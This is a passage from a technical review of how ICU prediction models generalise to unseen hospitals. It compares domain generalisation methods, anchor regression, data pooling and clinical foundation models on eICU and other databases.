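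**Harmonisation removes the differences.** Spathis and Hyland suspect that processing during data collection made the hospitals look more alike. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to critics of a model for treating sepsis, gives some support for this. It explains that laboratory results and bedside vital signs reach eICU through standard interfaces at nearly every hospital, while other data depend on what each hospital has installed. Many hospitals, for example, have no real-time infusion pump rates. The models that predicted death relied mostly on the standardised data, while the models that failed in the Midwest used codes.

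Singh and colleagues could tell every pair of hospitals apart using standardised measurements, so harmonisation did not make the hospitals identical. It may have removed differences in format but left differences in patients, which a model can handle more easily. Testing this would require records from the same hospitals before and after harmonisation, and none of these studies had both.

**Predicting death may be a stable task.** The relation between a patient's measurements and the chance of dying may be much the same in any American ICU. This would fit the failure on readmission, and the finding that models lose less performance between databases when predicting death than when predicting sepsis or kidney injury. The relation seems more stable for ranking patients by risk than for estimating their probability of death. At the hospitals that Johnson and colleagues held out, the number of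 deaths ranged from 0.56 to 1.43 times the number their model predicted. With 40 expected deaths, chance alone would usually keep that ratio between about 0.7 and 1.3. So some hospitals probably had higher or lower death rates than their patients' records suggested, even where the model still ranked patients well.

**Small samples** are a good explanation for the result of the search by Spathis and Hyland. Few deaths make a gap hard to detect, and few local patients make the oracle weak, which shrinks the gap. Sample size is a poor explanation for the South, a test region with thousands of patients, where the oracle with access to all regions still had no advantage.

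The most likely explanation combines these accounts. Models that use standard measurements from many American hospitals to rank ICU patients by their risk of death do so nearly as well, on average, at American hospitals they weren't trained on. Individual hospitals can still differ from that average, but eICU has too few deaths at most of them to show which ones do. These conclusions don't apply to models that predict other outcomes or use less standardised inputs.

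### What should a benchmark check first?

Before calling a hospital OOD, researchers should compare the outside model with an oracle trained at that hospital, giving both the same amount of training data and tuning. They should also add local patients to the training data gradually, as Johnson and colleagues did. If the local model is still improving after all the local patients have been added, it is too weak a benchmark, and an oracle trained on all hospitals together is the better comparison.

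The gap needs its own confidence interval, calculated by scoring both models on the same resampled patients. Two overlapping intervals, one for each model, don't settle whether the models differ. If each AUROC has standard error s and the two errors have correlation r, the difference has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

Suppose both AUROCs are about 0.80, a tenth of patients die and r is 0.7. With 1,000 test patients, the difference has a standard error of about 0.021, so a gap of 0.05 would usually be detectable. With 320 patients, the standard error is about 0.037 and the same gap could easily arise by chance.

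If researchers search many hospitals for those where a model performs worst, they should confirm the result on patients not used in the search. They should also simulate the search with hospitals that are all equally easy for the model, to see how large the worst drops would be by chance.

Differences in the records or in demographics can suggest where to look for a loss, but they can't replace outcomes. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) estimates a model's loss in a new population from records without outcomes, and in its eICU experiments the estimates tracked the true loss better than simpler methods did. The method assumes that patients with the same record have the same risk in the training population and the new one. This assumption fails under concept shift, and the paper acknowledges that the data can't test it directly.

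A model's performance, including its calibration, also needs to be scored separately at each hospital. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* uses data from 82 eICU hospitals to show how pooled results can mislead. Its models give a set of possible outcomes for each patient, and these sets are meant to include the true outcome for 90% of patients. If they do so for 85% of patients at one hospital and 95% at another of the same size, the pooled figure matches the 90% target even though neither hospital does. The paper's calibration method beat the standard one for all three models when the hospitals were pooled. When they were scored separately, the advantage shrank for all three models and reversed for one.

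Finally, the benchmark should specify the outcome and inputs as well as the hospital, and repeat the test with at least one outcome that depends on staff decisions. Models that predicted death from vital signs transferred well to the Midwest, but one that predicted readmission from codes did not. To find out whether the codes or the outcome caused the failure, researchers would need to test all four combinations of inputs and outcomes on the same patients.

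## Do training methods designed for unseen hospitals work?

When the Midwest was held out, ordinary training (ERM) predicted readmission little better than guessing, and some methods designed for unseen hospitals recovered part of the lost performance. These methods have done poorly on most other clinical data. On chest X-rays and on ICU records from three countries, none of the standard ones beat ERM consistently, and some did much worse. Anchor regression, a method from statistics, has produced small gains on new ICU databases, mainly on those least like the training data.

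### What each method changes

ERM ignores which hospital a record came from. The alternatives use that information, and each relies on an assumption about what hospitals have in common.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) minimises the risk in the worst training environment:

$$\min_f \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \hat{R}_e(f)$$

The algorithm gives each training hospital a weight and raises the weight where the loss is currently highest. The assumption is that the new hospital will be no harder than the hardest training hospital. That holds if its patients are a mixture of the training hospitals' patients, but not if they are a new kind of patient.

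Variance risk extrapolation (VREx) adds a penalty when the m training environments have unequal risks:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e} \hat{R}_e(f) + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_e\big(\hat{R}_e(f)\big)$$

The assumption here is that a model with unequal losses across hospitals relies on something that differs between them, and that may differ more at the next one. Of the two invented models from the first section, the first has risks of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.50, and the second has risks of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.35. The variances are 0.02 and 0.00007, so the second model scores better under VREx once λ exceeds about 2. It also scores better under GroupDRO, because its maximum risk is lower.

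GroupDRO and VREx both treat a high loss as a fault in the model, but outcomes are harder to predict at some hospitals than at others. Suppose a model's predicted risk for each patient is simply the death rate in that patient's database. Its cross-entropy is 0.21 in eICU, where 5.5% of patients in the four-database study died, and 0.44 in Amsterdam, where 15.8% did. GroupDRO would concentrate on Amsterdam for that reason alone, and VREx could lower its penalty by making predictions for eICU worse.

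Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the model into a part Φ that turns a record into features and a classifier w that turns features into a prediction. It requires the same classifier to be the best one in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e \hat{R}_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} \hat{R}_e(w' \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

Zhang and colleagues, for example, added a misleading column to the eICU records. A positive entry multiplies the odds of death by 9 in a region where the column is wrong for 10% of patients, but by only 4 where it is wrong for 20%. No single weight on the column is best in both regions, so Φ should leave it out. Solving the problem exactly is too hard when the model is a neural network, so developers instead add a penalty that is zero when no small change to the classifier would lower the loss in any environment.

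CORAL (correlation alignment) aligns the averages and covariances of the network's internal features across the training hospitals, on the assumption that features which look alike everywhere carry stable medical information. But the patients themselves may differ between hospitals. If the averages match exactly, a linear final layer gives every hospital the same average score, even when the death rate is three times as high at one as at another.

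Meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG) simulates the move to a new hospital during training. At each step, the algorithm holds out some training environments as a test set and computes an update that would lower the loss on the others. It then adjusts the model so that the loss on the held-out environments would also fall after that update. This helps if the new hospital differs from the training hospitals in much the same way as those hospitals differ from one another.

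### Chest X-rays and planted shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues compared ERM, the five algorithms above and two others: RVP, which replaces VREx's variance with a standard deviation, and IGA, which aligns the gradients from different environments. They trained models on two American X-ray collections and tested them on PadChest, where the task was to recognise either pneumonia alone or eight findings at once. The table gives AUROCs for settings chosen on the training collections, with standard deviations over five repeats in brackets.

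| Model | Pneumonia | Eight findings (average) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.718 (0.053) | 0.862 (0.007) |
| GroupDRO | 0.725 (0.048) | 0.856 (0.004) |
| IRM | 0.711 (0.076) | 0.857 (0.019) |
| VREx | 0.719 (0.029) | 0.846 (0.006) |
| RVP | 0.727 (0.026) | 0.847 (0.019) |
| IGA | 0.639 (0.051) | 0.794 (0.028) |
| CORAL | 0.756 (0.007) | 0.855 (0.010) |
| MLDG | 0.600 (0.035) | 0.803 (0.009) |
| Oracle, PadChest only | 0.841 (0.022) | 0.894 (0.006) |
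| Oracle, all collections | 0.812 (0.020) | 0.900 (0.004) |

There was a gap to close here, and CORAL closed about 30% of it for pneumonia. But ERM's score varied so much between repeats that CORAL's lead could easily be chance. For the eight findings, no method beat ERM. When the researchers tuned on a separate collection instead, GroupDRO came out ahead on the eight findings (0.860 against 0.845), but ERM had reached 0.862 when tuned on the training collections.

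On unaltered eICU records, there was no performance gap to close. In the South, the methods designed for unseen hospitals scored between 0.856 and 0.876, while standard training by empirical risk minimisation (ERM) scored 0.879. Strong penalties lowered scores on these records, so a method that ties with ERM may do so only because tuning set its penalty close to zero.

The misleading column made a better test. It was wrong for 90% of patients in the South, so a model that used only this column would have an AUROC of 0.10 there. A model trained without it scored 0.87 to 0.88. The table shows the best of the seven special methods in each case, which overstates how well they work, because nobody could have known beforehand which would do best.

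| Column wrong in the three training regions | Tuned on | ERM | Best special method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 10%, 20% | Training regions | 0.305 | 0.400 (IGA) |
| 0%, 10%, 20% | Validation region | 0.678 | 0.733 (IRM) |
| 20%, 30%, 40% | Training regions | 0.694 | 0.726 (IGA) |
| 20%, 30%, 40% | Validation region | 0.697 | 0.757 (IGA) |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | Training regions | 0.865 | 0.872 (CORAL) |
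| 40%, 50%, 60% | Validation region | 0.865 | 0.868 (IRM) |

With the strongest shortcut, the best special method tuned on the training regions gained almost 0.10 but still did worse than guessing. Tuning ERM on the validation region instead gained 0.37. With the weakest shortcut, the special methods gained almost nothing.

In a second experiment, the researchers altered patients' admission weights to link them to death, with the link reversed in the South. When the link varied more between the training regions but kept the same average strength, ERM's score rose from 0.388 to 0.556, and the best score from a special method rose from 0.440 to 0.655. Making the training data more varied raised the score more than switching from ERM to any special method did.

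A third experiment dropped patients to create a false link between sex and death. Among the remaining patients, 60–80% of men and 5–15% of women died in the training regions, compared with 10% of men and 50% of women in the South. ERM scored 0.766 without the patient's sex as an input and 0.652 with it. The best special methods scored 0.782 and 0.657, respectively. Few methods narrowed the gap between the sexes in the share of deaths missed, and those that did were less accurate overall.

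### Twelve tests on four ICU databases

Rockenschaub and colleagues studied larger natural gaps. For each of three outcomes, they trained models on three databases and tested them on the fourth. They compared ERM with five methods, including Fishr, which pushes the gradients to vary similarly within each environment. All models used the same kind of recurrent network, and the researchers chose settings using held-out patients from the training databases. The table gives AUROCs from the study's preprint.

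| Outcome | Test database | ERM | GroupDRO | CORAL | MLDG | VREx | Fishr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Amsterdam | 0.819 | 0.823 | 0.816 | 0.825 | 0.822 | 0.803 |
| Death | Bern | 0.791 | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.791 | 0.679 |
| Death | eICU | 0.827 | 0.826 | 0.828 | 0.820 | 0.818 | 0.803 |
| Death | MIMIC-IV | 0.833 | 0.848 | 0.835 | 0.837 | 0.824 | 0.690 |
| Kidney injury | Amsterdam | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.851 | 0.840 | 0.802 | 0.699 |
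| Kidney injury | Bern | 0.683 | 0.686 | 0.713 | 0.682 | 0.754 | 0.730 |
| Kidney injury | eICU | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.723 | 0.743 | 0.656 | 0.636 |
| Kidney injury | MIMIC-IV | 0.835 | 0.833 | 0.822 | 0.825 | 0.746 | 0.696 |
| Sepsis | Amsterdam | 0.742 | 0.728 | 0.738 | 0.731 | 0.674 | 0.562 |
| Sepsis | Bern | 0.746 | 0.734 | 0.744 | 0.726 | 0.688 | 0.616 |
| Sepsis | eICU | 0.711 | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.672 | 0.596 |
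| Sepsis | MIMIC-IV | 0.787 | 0.785 | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.728 | 0.584 |

Averaged over the twelve tests, GroupDRO is 0.001 above ERM. CORAL is 0.007 below it, MLDG 0.010, VREx 0.038 and Fishr 0.112.

The largest gain came from VREx, which raised the score for predicting kidney injury in Bern from 0.683 to 0.754, closing about half the gap to a model trained in Bern. On the other three databases, VREx lowered the kidney-injury score by 0.054 to 0.148. Across all four databases it lowered the score by an average of 0.055, so a developer who adopted VREx based on the Bern result alone would, on average, have made predictions worse.

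GroupDRO was never significantly worse than ERM and was significantly better in two tests, by 0.011 and 0.015. The threshold for significance was lenient, at p < 0.1 across five cross-validation folds. With five folds, a paired rank test reaches that level only when one method does better in all five. If the special methods made no difference, we would still expect them to have about two such wins by chance in 60 comparisons. GroupDRO's two wins are therefore weak evidence of a benefit, though the results suggest that it does little harm.

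Fishr's sepsis scores are so low that poor tuning may partly explain them. The researchers tried ten random combinations of settings for each model, and perhaps none had a weak enough penalty. Better tuning could bring Fishr closer to ERM, but that would not show that it can beat ERM.

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports a similar result for methods that recognise people's activities from their phones' motion sensors. None of the alternative objectives significantly beat ERM overall, and in one of the two settings several did significantly worse. The most competitive method was ERM++, a refined version of ordinary training. Its average gain of 0.8 points over plain ERM was not statistically significant, and it beat plain ERM in 52.9% of runs across all the settings tried.

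### Anchor regression

Londschien and colleagues had better results with anchor regression, which penalises a model for being wrong on average in any one environment. Write $y_i$ for patient i's outcome, $X_i\beta$ for a linear model's prediction and $n_e$ for the number of samples from environment e. Anchor regression chooses the coefficients β that minimise

$$\sum_{e}\left[\sum_{i \in e}(y_i - X_i\beta)^2 + (\gamma - 1)\,\frac{1}{n_e}\Big(\sum_{i \in e}(y_i - X_i\beta)\Big)^2\right]$$

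A residual is the outcome minus the prediction. Suppose an environment has 100 patients and a mean residual of 0.5. The residuals add up to 50. Squaring that sum and dividing by the number of patients gives 25, which is multiplied by γ − 1 to get the penalty. With γ = 1, the penalty is zero and the method is ordinary least squares. With γ = 4, the penalty is 75. If half the patients had residuals of 0.5 and the other half −0.5, the penalty would be zero for any γ because the residuals would cancel out.

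An invented example shows how this can help at a new hospital. A drug raises blood pressure by 10 points. Doctors give it to the sickest patients, whose pressure would otherwise be 15 points lower than other patients', so treated patients still end up 5 points lower. Hospitals C and D have equally ill patients, but C gives the drug to 20% of them and D to 60%, so average pressure is 4 points higher at D.

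If we fit a straight line that predicts pressure from treatment alone, using equal numbers of patients from C and D, least squares gives treatment a coefficient of −2.5. This is between the difference within hospitals (−5) and the drug's effect (+10). The line's predictions are on average 2.5 points too high at C and 2.5 too low at D. Anchor regression penalises these average errors, so the coefficient rises to 1.7 with γ = 4 and approaches 10 as γ grows.

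The table shows how much squared error each line adds at a new hospital, compared with the best line for that hospital.

| Share treated at the new hospital | Least squares (γ = 1) | Anchor regression (γ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | 10.7 |
| 80% | 26.0 | 18.2 |
| 100% | 56.3 | 25.0 |

The penalty makes predictions worse at a hospital that prescribes much like C and D, because treated patients there do have lower pressure. It improves predictions at hospitals that prescribe far more. More generally, if environments differ through linear shifts, anchor regression minimises the worst-case error over new environments that differ in the same directions as the training environments, but by more. A larger γ protects against larger differences.

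Londschien and colleagues also introduced anchor boosting, which applies the same penalty to a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Trees can represent nonlinear relationships, but the theoretical guarantee doesn't cover trees.

### Gains on nine databases

The researchers predicted creatinine 24 hours ahead and lactate four hours ahead, both on a logarithmic scale, as well as kidney injury and circulatory failure. They held out each of the six core databases in turn. They also trained models on all six and tested them on the three unusual databases (NWICU, PICdb and Zigong).

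For predicting creatinine, anchor boosting lowered the squared error by about 1% on eICU, HiRID, the older Boston records and NWICU, and by about 3% on PICdb, the children's hospital database. Linear anchor regression lowered it by 1% to 3% on the Salzburg database, Zigong and PICdb. For predicting kidney injury, anchor boosting raised the AUPRC by about 1% on some databases and about 4% on PICdb. Other databases showed no clear gain.

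To put a 1% gain in practical terms, the researchers estimated how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own. On the older Boston records, matching the best anchor boosting model took about twice as many patients as matching the same model without the penalty. Linear anchor regression roughly doubled the number needed on eICU, Salzburg and Zigong. PICdb had the largest percentage gain, but fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the anchor models there.

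These gains depend on choosing γ well, which is difficult. The usual approach is to hold out each training database in turn and keep the γ with the lowest average error. This typically selected values between 1 and 4, which the researchers consider reasonable for the core databases but too small for the unusual ones. Unusual hospitals need a larger γ because they differ from the training hospitals more than the training hospitals differ from one another, and the training data can't show how much more. Choosing γ by the error on the worst database instead of the average doesn't solve this, since that database may just have outcomes that are hard to predict.

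The best γ for linear models also depends on ordinary regularisation, which shrinks the coefficients to prevent overfitting. Making this regularisation ten times stronger lowered the best γ about tenfold. Londschien and colleagues know of no earlier work that reports or explains this.

It is also unclear why the method works. In theory, the environments should come from something outside the patient's illness, such as the database. But the researchers also tried defining them by diagnosis codes, which staff usually assign at the end of a stay, and by individual patients. Linear anchor regression could still improve lactate predictions on Salzburg, NWICU and PICdb. The researchers take this as a sign that the method tolerates violations of its assumptions, but part of the gain may instead come from a general smoothing effect that has little to do with causes.

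*Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (2026) reports larger gains from a penalty that balances the distributions of a model's internal features. In a cross-hospital test with MIMIC-III and AmsterdamUMCdb, the penalty lowered root-mean-square error by 2.7% to 11.5%, a drop of about 5% to 22% in squared error. The result is promising, but it comes from a single pair of hospitals, and VREx also looked good in one test out of twelve.

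Results were more mixed in *Higher-Order Domain Generalization in Magnetic Resonance-Based Assessment of Alzheimer's Disease* (2026), which tests a method that randomly alters statistics of the features computed from brain scans during training. On one outside group of patients, the method beat MixUp, which blends training examples, by 1.4 to 3.4 points, but a third method had the highest accuracy.

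### Methods that find their own environments

All the methods so far require a label for the environment each record came from, but hospital or region may be a poor way to define environments. Two patients with heart failure in different states may have more in common than either has with a trauma patient in their own hospital. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization and How to Fix It* (2026) gives a practical reason to do without these labels: clinical datasets often lack reliable information about where records came from.

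Yang, Westover and Sun (2023), in *ManyDG*, treat every patient as a separate environment. Their method takes two samples from the same patient, such as two hospital visits, and a network turns each into a list of numbers v. A second network estimates a list z, which should describe what is peculiar to that patient. To train it, the method tries to reconstruct one sample's v from the other sample's z and the first sample's outcome. That works only if z contains whatever the two samples share apart from the outcome. The method then removes the part of v that points in the direction of z,

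$$v_{\perp} = v - \frac{\langle v, z\rangle}{\lVert z\rVert^2}\, z$$

and predicts from the remainder. If v is (3, 4) and z is (1, 0), the remainder is (0, 4). The assumption is that personal peculiarities and medically useful information lie in different directions. If a patient's peculiarity is a chronic illness that raises the risk of readmission, removing it loses information.

Yang and colleagues tested ManyDG on predicting readmission in eICU, where it raised the AUPRC from 0.704 to 0.726. They divided the data at random and held out no hospital, so the result doesn't show that the method helps at new hospitals.

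Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *An Iterative Self-Learning Framework for Medical Domain Generalization*, take nearly the opposite approach with their method, SLDG. They argue that the same sign can mean different things in different patients. Fever, for example, is normal with a viral infection but worrying with heart disease. For each type of information, such as diagnoses or drugs, SLDG groups similar patients and trains a small classifier for each group. It rebuilds the groups every 20 passes through the data. For a new patient, it combines the classifiers' predictions, giving more weight to the groups the patient most resembles. This can work at a new hospital if its patients fall into familiar groups that are merely more or less common there.

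UdonCare, by Hu and colleagues, uses medical knowledge to form the groups. It starts from the official hierarchy of diagnosis codes, in which specific diseases sit under broader categories, and merges codes into their parent category when the model represents the diseases similarly. In one example it merged all types of heart failure but kept several types of rheumatic fever apart. It then removes each patient's group information with the same projection as ManyDG. Adding procedures and drugs to the hierarchy made the groups finer but barely changed accuracy. For the readmission task, the number of categories rose from 438 to 1,097, and the share of patients with at least one other patient in the same group fell from 89% to 54%.

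Both teams compared their methods on eICU with the Midwest held out. The table gives AUROCs for readmission within 15 days. DANN is an older method that trains features so that a second network can't use them to predict which environment the data came from.

| Model | Wu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.510 | 0.513 |
| MLDG | 0.525 | 0.543 |
| DANN | 0.538 | 0.543 |
| IRM | 0.538 | 0.583 |
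| ManyDG | 0.549 | 0.602 |
| SLDG | 0.623 | 0.595 |
| UdonCare | – | 0.621 |
| Oracle | 0.677 | 0.693 |

In each column, the study's own method ranks first. SLDG beats ManyDG by 0.074 in the study that introduced it and loses by 0.007 in the other. The two studies prepared the data differently, so both sets of results could be right, but they don't establish how the three methods rank. In both studies, every special method beat ERM, and the best closed 60% to 68% of the gap to the oracle, far more than any method achieved consistently in the other clinical tests.

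The size of these gains should be treated with caution. Wu and colleagues chose the Midwest because a pilot study had shown the largest gap there, and ERM's accuracy in that region was very low. SLDG also depends heavily on how it forms its groups: its AUROC fell from 0.623 to 0.553 when a standard clustering algorithm formed the same number of groups. The standard deviations in that study come from resampling, so they may leave out the variation between training runs. A team with no method of its own to promote should repeat the comparison and tune every method equally.

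Wu and colleagues' results also help explain why models failed in the Midwest. With the same inputs, which included diagnosis and treatment codes, their ERM model predicted death with an AUROC of 0.803, compared with 0.824 for SLDG and 0.839 for the oracle. The ERM model lost about 11% of the oracle's advantage over guessing for death and 94% for readmission. The choice of outcome therefore explains much of the failure, and using codes doesn't by itself make a model useless in a new region.

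### Why are the gains usually so small?

Some tests had little real shift to overcome, which may explain these results. In predicting death in the South, no method could have beaten ERM by much. But a lack of shift can't explain the results on the X-rays or the four ICU databases, where oracles clearly beat ERM and the special methods still failed to close the gap.

The number of environments matters more. Methods that look for stable patterns need enough hospitals to tell them from coincidences. Suppose local habits link some measurement to death, and the direction of the link is a coin toss at each hospital. With three training hospitals, the link will point the same way at all of them a quarter of the time. With ten, that will happen only about once in 500 times. Zhang and colleagues had three training regions for eICU and two training collections for X-rays, and Rockenschaub and colleagues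 had three training databases, so VREx was estimating a variance from two or three numbers.

Training on more hospitals might not give the special methods a lasting advantage, though, because ERM improves with more hospitals too. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that the special methods might help most at some intermediate number of hospitals. A good test would be to treat each large eICU hospital as its own environment, instead of merging hospitals into regions, and then test the models on data from other countries.

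The penalty is also hard to tune, because its best strength depends on how different the new hospital is, and developers without its data don't know that. They usually tune on held-back patients from the training hospitals, which favours a weak penalty because anything that predicts well at those hospitals looks useful. In DomainBed, IRM had a large lead on Colored MNIST only when the researchers tuned on the test environment. Anchor regression has a milder form of the same problem.

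Finally, the penalties can remove useful information. In the invented drug example, γ = 4 made predictions worse at any hospital that prescribed like the training hospitals. CORAL removes real differences in how ill patients are, and VREx can reduce accuracy where prediction is easy. Strong penalties lowered scores in the South, and VREx did worse than ERM in nine of the twelve ICU tests, as we would expect if penalties often remove useful information. This loss of information and the lack of environments are the most convincing explanations, because they can account for failures even where the gap was large.

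Under concept shift, a single rule for all hospitals may be the wrong goal. At the invented hospitals A and B, patients with identical records had different risks, so a model without information about the hospital can't predict both risks correctly. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that in this case, information about the environment at the time of prediction can improve on pooled ERM. In its experiments on the image dataset PACS, adding this information raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.6 points with small pretrained networks and by 0 to 0.8 points with large ones. A hospital could provide similar information, such as its country and type of ICU. It could also provide patient records without outcomes, but using them would make this domain adaptation.

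## What do more hospitals, larger models and local data add?

When Zhang and colleagues deliberately added a shortcut to the eICU records, more varied training data raised scores more than any special training method did. Developers can pool records from more hospitals, train a larger model, or add records from the hospital that will use the model. Many studies change two of these at once, so it is hard to tell which one helped.

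### Pooling three databases to predict in a fourth

Rockenschaub and colleagues trained models on three of four ICU databases together and tested them on the fourth. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four test databases, based on the scores given earlier for single databases and for ordinary pooled training (ERM).

| Outcome | One outside database (average) | Best outside database | Three outside databases pooled | Local database |
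|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.784 | 0.824 | 0.818 | 0.853 |
| Kidney injury | 0.746 | 0.833 | 0.795 | 0.873 |
| Sepsis | 0.692 | 0.742 | 0.747 | 0.788 |

The single-database models used a convolutional network and the pooled ones a recurrent network, so differences of about 0.01 between them mean little. Pooling recovered 49% of the average loss for death, 38% for kidney injury and 57% for sepsis. For death and sepsis it did about as well as the best single source, which is useful because a developer can't know beforehand which source will be best for a new hospital.

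The researchers suggest that, as more hospitals are pooled, a model trained on all of them will perform at least as well as one trained on the most suitable single source. Kidney injury is an exception, since in Amsterdam a model trained on MIMIC-IV alone scored 0.907 and the pooled model scored 0.856. One possible cause is the Bern data, whose kidney-injury labels seem to differ from the others.

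Differences in base rates explain some of the pooled models' tendency to overestimate risk. In the three databases pooled to predict death in eICU, 8.7% of stays ended in death, compared with 5.5% in eICU. The rate of kidney injury was 37% in the pool used for Amsterdam and 19% in Amsterdam. But base rates can't be the whole explanation. If they were, the pooled model would have underestimated the risk of death in Amsterdam, where the death rate was far above the pool's.

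This experiment doesn't separate the effect of more diverse training data from the effect of more training data. For predicting death in Amsterdam, adding Bern and MIMIC-IV to eICU adds both two sources and about 65,000 stays.

Hospitals can get much of the benefit of pooling their records without handing them over. In federated training, each hospital trains the model on its own data and shares only the model updates. MedTech Spectrum's *Federated AI models enable hospitals to train across decentralised patient records* describes a test on 122,251 ICU hospitalisations from three American health systems, in which federated training kept most of the performance of training centrally on pooled records. All three systems supplied training data, so the test compares ways of sharing data and doesn't show how the model would perform at a fourth system.

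### Separating size, diversity and local data

A simplified calculation shows why these three things can have different effects. Suppose a model has a single coefficient, and its true value varies between hospitals with variance τ². Estimating it from N patients adds a sampling variance of v/N. If developers pool H hospitals of equal size, the expected squared error of the pooled coefficient at a new hospital is

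$$\tau^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{H} + \frac{v}{N}$$

Adding patients shrinks only the last term, and adding hospitals shrinks the middle one. The first term is how far the new hospital differs from the average, and only information about that hospital can reduce it.

A model trained on n local patients has an error of v/n. Setting this equal to the error from the external data gives K, the number of local patients needed to match the external data. The table uses the invented value v = 3,000τ².

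| Hospitals in the pool | Patients in the pool | Worth in local patients (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,304 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 1,478 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2,143 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 2,655 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 3,000 |

Compared with using 10,000 patients from one hospital, using 100,000 from that hospital raises K by 13%, while using 10,000 drawn from ten hospitals raises it by 64%. If developers combine the external and local estimates with ideal weights, the result is as good as a local model trained on n + K patients.

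Real models can exceed the limit of 3,000. The calculation assumes one average coefficient for all patients, whereas a flexible model can learn that a drug or a laboratory value means different things in different kinds of patients. A larger pool of hospitals is also more likely to include one that resembles the new hospital, which is how Rockenschaub and colleagues explain the good results within eICU.

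### Models pretrained on patient records

Developers train a foundation model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, they train a network to fill in hidden parts of each patient's record or to predict what comes next. The answers are already in the record, so developers can use hospital stays that have no usable label for sepsis or kidney injury. In the second stage, they use the network's summary of a patient as the starting point for predicting specific outcomes.

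Developers can apply such a model unchanged at a new hospital (zero-shot use), fine-tune it on local patients with known outcomes, or continue pretraining it on local records without outcomes.

Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2025) introduced ICareFM, the largest of these ICU models, in *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*. They released a preview in August 2025 and the full preprint in April 2026. The training data contain more than a billion measurements from 650,000 stays in the United States, Europe and China.

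ICareFM learns to predict how long it will be until something happens. In a common version of this kind of training, the model estimates for each future hour k the chance $h_k$ that an event occurs then, given that it hasn't occurred yet. The event might be a fall in blood pressure below some limit. If it occurs in hour t, the loss is

$$-\log h_t - \sum_{k<t}\log(1-h_k)$$

If the patient leaves after T hours without the event, the first term disappears and the sum runs over all T hours. The model still learns from the incomplete record that the event did not happen within T hours. Combining the hourly chances gives the risk over any period. For example, a constant chance of 2% an hour means a 15% risk over eight hours. A model trained on many kinds of events can therefore make some predictions it was not specifically trained to make.

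According to *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, ICareFM consistently beat conventional models and other recent foundation models, and the tests included hospitals absent from its training data. Londschien and colleagues describe its scaling law: quadrupling the external data helps about as much as doubling the local data. If E external stays are worth L local patients, this means

$$L = c\sqrt{E}$$

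for some constant c. Suppose 160,000 external stays are worth 2,000 local patients. Then 640,000 are worth 4,000, and it would take 2.56 million to reach 8,000. External data keep helping, but each further local patient's worth costs more of them. If the extra stays come from new hospitals, size and diversity grow together, and the law can't show which of them is responsible.

The evidence for a benefit from larger models is weaker. At new hospitals, ICareFM performs as well as a model trained on several thousand local patients. Londschien and colleagues found similar numbers for boosted decision trees trained on much of the same data. The comparison is rough because the tasks and methods differed, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from the data. Bohlen and colleagues even found that flexible models lost more accuracy than simple ones when transferred between Dresden and Boston.

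ICareFM has since been tested at Robert Bosch Krankenhaus, a hospital in Stuttgart, according to a talk summary published by CAIM (2026), a centre for medical AI in Vienna. The speaker, Moritz Fuchs, is one of ICareFM's developers. After adaptation in stages, ICareFM beat local models trained on more than 60,000 stays. The evaluation covered seven tasks. By then, the harmonised collection had grown to 16 datasets and 1.1 million stays.

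This result is impressive for a hospital with so much data of its own, but it is for the adapted model, and the summary doesn't include the number of local patients used for adaptation. If adaptation used all 60,000 stays, the result shows that pretraining helps even with a large local dataset. If it used a few hundred, pretraining would greatly reduce the local data needed.

The smaller generative model in *TWICE* (2026) has no such adaptation stage, and its results were mixed. It predicts the next event in a patient's record, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its home data come from Mass General Brigham in Boston. The table compares it with the strongest conventional model for predicting death in hospital.

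| Test data | TWICE | Conventional model | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 0.818 | 0.833 | −0.014 (−0.028 to −0.001) |
| eICU | 0.843 | 0.805 | +0.038 (+0.021 to +0.055) |

On data from the original hospital, TWICE was 0.015 behind, about the same gap as on MIMIC-IV, which also comes from Boston. It was ahead only on eICU, whose hospitals are spread across the United States. Pretraining may help more when the new hospitals are less like the original, but two databases are too few to establish that.

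### Adapting models from Stanford and Boston

*A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* took a model pretrained on 2.57 million patients at Stanford and adapted it to SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and to the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data. Across eight prediction tasks, the adapted model matched boosted trees trained on all the local data. When few labelled patients were available, it did 13% better than the trees.

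Continued pretraining on local records improved the model further, so that it needed fewer than 1% of the labelled examples to match the fully trained trees. It was also 60% to 90% more sample-efficient than a foundation model pretrained from scratch on local records.

The 1% figure refers only to labelled data. The continued pretraining also used unlabelled local records, and both hospitals had many thousands of those, so the figure doesn't mean that a small hospital can manage with 1% of the data. Needing fewer labels helps most when a doctor has to read charts to decide who had the outcome. Deaths are already in the record, so needing fewer labels to predict them helps a hospital with few patients much less.

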